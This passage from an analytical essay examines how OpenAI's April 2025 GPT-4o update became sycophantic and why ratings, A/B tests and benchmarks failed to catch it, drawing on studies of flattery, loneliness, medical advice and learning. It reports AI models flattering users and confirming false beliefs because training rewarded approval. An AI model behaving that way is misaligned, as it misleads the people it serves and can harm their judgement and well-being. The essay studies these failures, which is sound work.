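| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.730 | 0.736 | 0.748 |

Three changes each raise *w*, which starts at 20%, by 4 percentage points. Any one of them alone raises *w* to 24%, and the candid answer still gets a higher reward, so an engineer who tests the changes separately sees no problem. Together they raise *w* to 32%, so the flattering answer gets a higher reward and training makes flattery more common.

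Ratings probably favour flattery because the rater is the person being flattered. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up, since it usually means something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

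OpenAI had other evidence that users could prefer a model more without its answers being better. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The longer text that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* describes early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. These versions hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

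Factors other than user feedback also contributed. OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. Some forms were already common in base models, while others, such as validating the user's feelings, increased sharply when developers trained the models on example answers. The new reward signal therefore probably amplified a tendency GPT-4o already had.

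### What each check missed

OpenAI's offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

Testing the update for sycophancy was feasible. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI published results from its own in August 2025. The case therefore shows that an offline test suite can omit an important behaviour, but it does not show that offline tests cannot detect that behaviour.

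In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asks what such a test would have shown. The answer depends partly on which model OpenAI used for comparison. If it had tested HH only against GG, which was already sycophantic, the difference might have looked small. Suppose a guardrail allows the share of sycophantic replies to rise by up to 5 percentage points per update. One update could raise the share from 8% to 12% and the next could raise it to 16%, and both updates would pass. A fixed ceiling of 10% would block the first update.

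The A/B test had a different fault. OpenAI treated its result as evidence that HH was good for users, but the test measured whether they liked HH and came back. It was an *invalid measurement* of whether HH was good for them, though there is no reason to think it measured the other two things badly. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

The test was also not independent of the training. Thumbs ratings were used in training and were among the test's metrics, so a model that had learned to earn them with flattery would do well in both.

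*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer A/B test might have helped if users had needed time to tire of the praise, but public complaints appeared within two days. The test may not have revealed the problem because participants see only their own conversations. Someone whose business plan receives lavish praise may believe it until they see screenshots of the model also praising a plan for a soggy cereal cafe.

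### How much weight should an expert warning get?

The staff who tried HH came closest to identifying the problem, though accounts differ on how close. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

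The developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over these judgements. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that models often seem slightly strange in ways that are hard to pin down.

Even a warning that is usually wrong can justify a delay. Suppose 5% of updates are seriously bad, and experts raise an alarm about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the others. Then

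P(bad | alarm) = 0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

Suppose about five in six of the testers' alarms are false. Delaying a launch after an alarm is still worthwhile if the delay would prevent the harm and a bad launch would be more than about six times as harmful as the delay. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise alarms or how often they are right, so nobody outside the company can replace these figures with real ones. OpenAI could keep a record of both, much as Bing labelled its past experiments.

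### Why averages miss rare harm

An A/B test that did look for mental health crises would need to be very large because such crises are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This figure is only an illustration here, since it dates from October 2025, when GPT-5 was the default. It also includes people whose signs were not caused by ChatGPT.

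With 100,000 users per arm, about 70 people in the control arm would show such signs. If a new version raised the rate by a fifth, the treatment arm would have about 84. The difference, divided by its standard error, is

z = (84 − 70) / √(84 + 70) ≈ 1.1

The gap is not statistically significant, which would require a z of about 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would need roughly 620,000 users per arm. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would affect 70,000 more people a week.

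Automatic detection makes a difference between the arms harder to detect. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of people in crisis and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 156 people in the control arm, including 100 false alarms, and about 167 in the treatment arm, which lowers z to 0.6.

The usual launch metrics would be even less sensitive. If the 14 additional people all changed their rating from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, the average for the arm would fall by less than 0.001 points, and these people might not lower the average at all. Some of the people in the New York Times investigation returned every day for hours, so a retention metric would have counted them as successes. In April, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

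Sycophantic replies are much more common than crises, so they are much easier to count. If 10% of the old version's replies and 14% of the new version's are sycophantic, grading 2,000 replies from each gives a z-score of 3.9. The company can run this test before any user sees the new version, but it measures a proxy for the harm rather than the harm itself.

A test for sycophancy also needs to measure subjects separately. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

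### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it might offer some models to volunteers in an "alpha" trial before launch. Volunteers are not a random sample, but they can describe problems that no metric measures.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the first results. On a fixed set of prompts that could elicit sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a reduction of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, so the offline test predicted the change in real use fairly well. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the graders used in training and in both tests could all miss the same kind of flattery.

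In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests. Such conversations are rare, so it wrote more than 1,000 for each subject, choosing cases likely to make a model fail. The table compares an updated GPT-5 with the August version. The offline reductions are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Subject | Undesired replies in the offline test | Offline reduction | Estimated reduction in real use |
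|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in all three cases, but not its size. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour for both columns, so the columns are not independent. Outside clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

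OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH would have counted as progress towards that goal because its users were more likely to return each day. In December, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues report. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, according to the text Low reposted.

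### Have the new checks worked?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026 even though it did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on a self-harm test (*GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, 2026). The share of acceptable replies to the standard set of difficult prompts fell from 93.6% to 88.4% (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies during online experiments, and said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed. It repeated that promise two months later with GPT-5.5 Instant.

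This was a better decision process than the one for HH, because OpenAI tested online for the harmful behaviour instead of relying on whether users were pleased. But OpenAI did not publish the test's size, and a small test could easily miss the problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 150 people in a test arm of 100,000. If the share of them who got a bad reply rose as much as it did offline, from 6.4% to 11.6%, their number would rise from about 10 to 17. That difference gives a z of only 1.5, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

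Replaying recent conversations with a new model lets a company look for rare replies without enrolling more users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that in earlier research this method could predict whether a model would produce far more disallowed content. OpenAI still calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

Outside researchers still find a lot of sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in its test conversations. When the researchers accessed GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025, it behaved in the opposite way from what another team had found in August, so a score measured at launch may soon be out of date. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies.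 All gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and newer models were not significantly better or worse than older ones.

A guardrail against sycophancy alone could also make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy, but the failure rate for coldness rose from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

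## Do good ratings and return visits mean that users are better off?

Users in the A/B test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave it good ratings and came back more often, even though it flattered them. A metric that is usually right will sometimes favour the worse version, so one bad launch doesn't prove that these metrics are bad.

Suppose a company compares 100 pairs of versions of its assistant and always launches the one that users rate higher. If that version is better for users in 65 of the pairs, ratings are a *noisy* proxy. The company makes 35 mistakes but does better than it would by tossing a coin. If the higher-rated version is better in 50 pairs, ratings are uninformative. If it is better in only 35, ratings *point the wrong way*, and the company would do better by tossing a coin. Collecting more ratings removes some of the mistakes that come from a noisy proxy, but it makes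 the company choose the worse version more consistently when ratings point the wrong way.

The answer can depend on how the assistant was changed. Ratings may rise when an assistant becomes more flattering, even if users end up worse off, and still be a fair guide to whether a new model writes working code.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for three kinds of distortion:

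- *Reality distortion*: the assistant confirms a false belief, for example that intelligence agencies are stalking the user.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands a moral judgement to the assistant, for example whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over a personal decision or message, for example by sending a break-up text that the assistant wrote.

To flag conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

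Severe cases were rare. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) had severe potential for reality distortion. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

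To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers graded more than 500,000 others, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They calculated

positivity rate = thumbs-up / (thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of positive ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects.

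The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the positivity rate was again above average. When they had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, it was well below average. This suggests that users give lower ratings only when they notice the harm. But the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on the user expressing regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

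There are other reasons for caution. Users decide for themselves whether to rate a conversation, and this alone could produce the difference. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with both ordinary and flagged conversations. In ordinary ones, 4% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so the positivity rate is 70%. In flagged ones, dissatisfied users tend to leave without a word, and only 1% of them rate. The positivity rate is then

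0.70 × 4% / (0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 1%) ≈ 90%

Some users may also want to defer to the assistant, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Someone worn out by a dispute with an insurer may be glad to send a letter that Claude wrote and never regret it. People also defer to doctors, often with good reason.

The study compares different conversations, so it can't show what would happen to ratings if Anthropic changed Claude to make distortion less likely. It gives a reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that higher ratings go with worse results for users in conversations about personal subjects.

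Sharma and colleagues got a different result from a *preference model*, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Companies use these models to score answers during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers that a standard preference model scored highest changed the share that took over the user's judgement very little, so the score was not useful for identifying such answers.

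### Flattering advice

An experiment can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two studies, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The table gives the estimated effects of the flattering replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

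| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the three experiments, flattering answers reduced participants' willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends by 28%, 21% and 10%, but participants rated these answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

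In these experiments, ratings and the wish to return favored the worse advice, at least if the participant owed an apology. If better advice usually earns better ratings, this is an example of the surrogate paradox. In the imagined disputes, the forum's readers had agreed that the person was at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Willingness to make amends also fell least in the experiment with real conflicts, which is the closest to normal use.

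The experiments had no neutral version, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of each difference between the approving and disapproving versions may therefore come from the disapproving one, which could have annoyed people and made them more willing to apologise. A company can compare two versions without a neutral baseline, but it is unlikely to consider launching an assistant that always disapproves. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions after a single exchange, not whether they later made up with anyone or used the assistant again.

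Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking users whether the assistant was fair would not have revealed the flattery. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose among several response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice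 was better. A company that relied on this choice would have picked the version that made users less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

### Heavy use and loneliness

People can also use an assistant more without being better off. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned how people interacted with it, for example by text or voice, and what kind of conversations they had. Neither had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness.

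Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, a much-reported correlation (Fortune, 2025). But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have more time or reason to chat. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a twelve-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. It found signs that loneliness made people more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use in turn made them lonelier.

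Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI experiment used the chatbot, so it could not compare use with non-use. Still, heavier use correlated with worse outcomes. This counts against usage as a launch metric, because a surrogate should at least correlate with better outcomes. But the correlation does not mean that any change that increases use will make people lonelier.

For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people asked to have daily conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they still rated their AI conversations as more pleasant, on average,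 than the control group rated theirs.

In this case, pleasantness was a misleading sign of whether participants were better off, though the harm may have been small. With 12,365 participants in two equal groups, even a difference of about 0.035 standard deviations would be statistically significant. Participants also had to talk to the AI every day, so the result may not apply to people who use an assistant when they want to.

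In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

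Two weeks without assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group (p = 0.028). That would move someone with median loneliness to about the 46th percentile. People in the two-week group also felt more social support (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person (by 0.18). Some described asking family for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking an AI. Going without assistants had no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked.

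Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The people who had gone without assistants for longer also felt more competent and more in control of their lives by then, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the experiment.

The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and when a study is too small for the effect it finds, a significant estimate tends to be too large. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied earned $80 for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day. People also dropped out unevenly. In the two-week group 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the control group. If the missing control participants were less lonely than those who stayed by about

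0.10 / 0.257 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

the difference in loneliness would disappear, assuming that the missing people in the other group were typical. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting statistically for dropout.

All of these people had been using ChatGPT regularly, yet a break made them slightly less lonely. The average effect on loneliness was unrelated to how much time people usually spent with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older accounts, whom a company would count as retention successes. For loneliness, long-term retention may therefore be a sign of harm rather than benefit. The experiment provides no evidence of harm or benefit to mood or general well-being.

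### Following advice without benefiting

Following an assistant's advice is another behaviour that looks like a sign of usefulness. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it in the advice trial described earlier. Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which chatted about hobbies.

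Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined well-being scale. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points but had no detectable effect on well-being at follow-up, so in this comparison following advice was not a useful proxy for well-being.

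Among people who discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But the same was true of people who discussed their hobbies and followed the suggestions they got, and the difference was if anything larger. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Without the hobby group, an analyst would probably have concluded that the advice helped.

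The proxy tracked well-being better in another comparison within the same trial. The researchers gave GPT-4o personal details about some participants, such as their age and survey answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05. However, the personalised advice was still no better for well-being than chatting about hobbies.

The trial found little sign of harm. A filter blocked the 0.09% of replies that might have contained harmful advice, and similar shares of people in every group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety. But the participants had only one conversation each and were not in crisis.

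### When wanting and liking separate

Return visits reflect *wanting*, the urge to seek an experience again, which psychologists distinguish from *liking*, the pleasure the experience gives. The two usually go together, but a person can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also from the institute, tested whether AI can produce this separation. The researchers adjusted an open model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to bond. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All rows except the last two use 100-point scales.

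| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | about +11 |
| How engaging, 20th session | about +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

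The warm versions lost most of their extra appeal, but people grew more attached to them. Over the month, users became sadder at the end of conversations and felt less understood by the AI, and both changes were stronger with the warmer versions. Individual ratings showed that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern occurred in one more person per 11 users when a relationship-seeking version discussed emotional subjects than when a relationship-avoiding version discussed politics.

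A company that counted return visits could easily mistake this attachment for usefulness. The experiment measured intentions to return, not how people freely use a commercial product, so it doesn't show how many extra visits attachment would bring. The wish to return also gave no indication of emotional and social health, since the warm versions neither helped nor harmed it on average.

When the researchers compared conversation topics, the topic with higher ratings led to slightly worse emotional health. They randomly assigned some people to discuss emotional matters and others to discuss politics. In the first session, people rated the emotional conversations 3.9 points more likeable than the political ones. After a month, the emotional health of people in the emotional group was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people in the politics group.

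### The case for trusting users' choices

Other studies have found that assistants benefit people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Assistants can also help in ways that loneliness scales don't measure, such as by raising test scores, as in the learning experiment discussed earlier.

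*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week experiment with first-year university students that may help reconcile these results with the less favourable ones. Some students texted a chatbot each day, some texted an unfamiliar student, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Those who used the chatbot were in a less negative mood after chatting than those who wrote in a journal. After two weeks, however, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. Ratings taken right after each chat could have measured mood accurately without showing whether the chatbot reduced loneliness.

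This experiment also offers some support for return visits as a metric. When it ended, students who had texted another person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. Continued use was therefore highest for the activity that had reduced loneliness. This was an easy test, because the three activities differed far more than two versions of an assistant do. An offline empathy score would have wrongly favored the chatbot, which expressed more empathy than the human partners.

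Another argument for trusting users' choices is that adults who decide to use an assistant know things about their lives that no questionnaire covers. A student may reasonably accept a slightly lonelier month to finish a dissertation. Finding a small rise in loneliness therefore doesn't show that the student chose badly, and a company that overrules its users' preferences may be replacing them with its own.

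The payment people would need to give up an assistant is one measure of how much they value it. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week, so their sample leaves out the people who value assistants most and who might lose more than they gain by stopping. The registration of the French trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists a similar measure for giving up personal conversations with AI for a week. The amount people require reflects benefits that a loneliness scale doesn't measure, but it can also rise because someone has become attached to the AI.

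Users' choices are better evidence of whether an assistant benefits them when they can tell how it affects them. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, and can switch to another assistant if it doesn't. But someone whose loneliness has risen by a tenth of a standard deviation probably won't notice, and certainly can't tell how much of the rise an assistant caused.

A break from the product lets people compare life with and without it, but the evidence on what they learn is unclear. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had taken the longer break reported spending less time with AI than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, there was no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. People may not have noticed that they were less lonely during the break, or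 they may have noticed and decided that the help was worth the added loneliness.

### Asking later

A company can make ratings more informative by asking for them later, when the user has had time to act on an answer and see what happens. For example, the relationship-seeking models led by 11 points in ratings of how engaging they were after the first session, but by only 4 points after a month. Even the later rating was too favourable as a guide to users' health, which had not improved at all.

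Two to three weeks after the conversation, Luettgau and colleagues asked people, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The answers were about the same whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby, which agrees with the well-being scales. In both groups, those who said they had followed the advice gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale. The delayed rating was therefore accurate when the researchers compared whole groups, but would have been misleading if they had looked only at people who followed the advice.

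In an A/B test, a company could pick conversations at random from each arm, wait a few weeks and ask something specific, such as "Did you get your deposit back?" or "Would you send that message again?" If about half of users answer yes, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points with 80% power takes roughly

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 10,000 answers per arm

If one user in ten replies, the company has to ask 100,000 people in each arm to get 10,000 replies, which is feasible for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Choosing whom to ask avoids much of the self-selection in thumbs ratings, but people can still decline to answer. The company should therefore compare response rates between the arms as well as the answers.

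Delayed ratings work only if users eventually find out what happened. Most of the people in Anthropic's data who had acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, and they might be just as grateful if surveyed a month later. Detecting this kind of harm requires a check against the facts. To measure gradual changes in loneliness or mood, researchers need to give standard questionnaires to both arms, which can show a difference that no individual would notice. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per arm, and an effect of 0.02 takes about 39,000.

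The comparison group matters even when the company measures well-being directly. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial designed to test whether a chatbot raises US college students' well-being or prevents it from declining. If students' well-being normally falls during a term, a chatbot that kept it steady would help them, but surveying only its users before and after would show no change.

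## Do benchmark scores predict what people achieve with an assistant?

Loneliness and mood change slowly, so it may be unreasonable to expect a test of a model alone to predict how an assistant affects them. Prediction should be easier for questions with a correct answer. If a model reliably identifies what a set of symptoms could mean, we would expect the people who consult it to find out too.

### Medical questions

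*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

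When the researchers gave them the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (interval 1.45 to 2.13).

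The transcripts help to locate the loss. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 68.6% of conversations, or 72% as often as when they had the whole scenario. At most about half of those mentions ended up in the user's answer:

0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

The first loss came partly from incomplete messages. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

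The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were correct. Users listed 1.33 on average, and 38.7% of those were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A company choosing among these three models would have got a different winner from each measurement:

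| Measurement | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions listed per user (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition to users most often, and its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

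Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions from a medical benchmark, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients did better than real participants, and their results predicted the participants' results only weakly, if at all.

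All three models date from 2024, and the researchers say it is unclear whether users would benefit from improvements in newer models. The multiplication above suggests that more medical knowledge would add little to a model that already names a relevant condition 95% of the time. Interviewing people as a doctor does could help more. But if the model then named a relevant condition to 95% of users and they still kept only half of its suggestions, about 48% would name one themselves, roughly the same as in the control group. Better models could help more with choosing a course of action, which the models often got wrong even when tested alone. Real patients might also do better than people reading a script, since they can feel their own symptoms and have more at stake.

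Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health found more encouraging results in clinical practice. Their study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant.

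This assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert when it found a possible mistake. Nobody had to decide what to ask it, and the person who read the alert had medical training. This avoids much of what went wrong in the British study, but training alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which AI didn't help radiologists and helped other doctors only marginally, while the AI alone did better than either group.

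Error rates are also a proxy for whether patients get better. When Penda asked patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit would be hard to detect by asking patients whether they feel better.

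### Practice scores and exam scores

A student can answer every practice question correctly with an assistant and learn nothing. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested for this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with only their usual materials, with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, or with a tutor version of GPT-4 whose prompt included teachers' hints and instructions not to give away answers. They then took an exam without help. The table compares each AI group with the usual-materials group.

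| Version | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | +48% | −17% |
| GPT-4 tutor | +127% | No significant difference |

A school that used practice scores as its launch metric would have adopted the plain version and lowered its exam results. It would have been right to prefer the tutor to the plain version, but wrong to expect the tutor's more than doubled practice scores to carry over to the exam. Asking students would not have revealed the problem, because those who used the plain version did not think they had learned less.

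Both versions used the same model, so any benchmark of that model would have given them the same score. The difference came from the prompt, which determined how much of the work the student still had to do.

Later trials of assistants designed for teaching have had better results. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students both with a GPT-4 tutor and in an active-learning class. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests taken right after the lesson. Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi ran a 2025 trial with 165 British pupils in which human tutors supervised messages written by an AI. Pupils who received these messages solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. The generative-AI learning experiment described at the start also found a gain.

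How people use the assistant therefore seems to matter more for learning than whether they have one. But several of the favourable results come from tests taken within minutes or days. In the trial mentioned earlier, people who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored lower on a test taken 45 days later.

The same loss can occur at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster and scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension test.

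### Are programmers faster?

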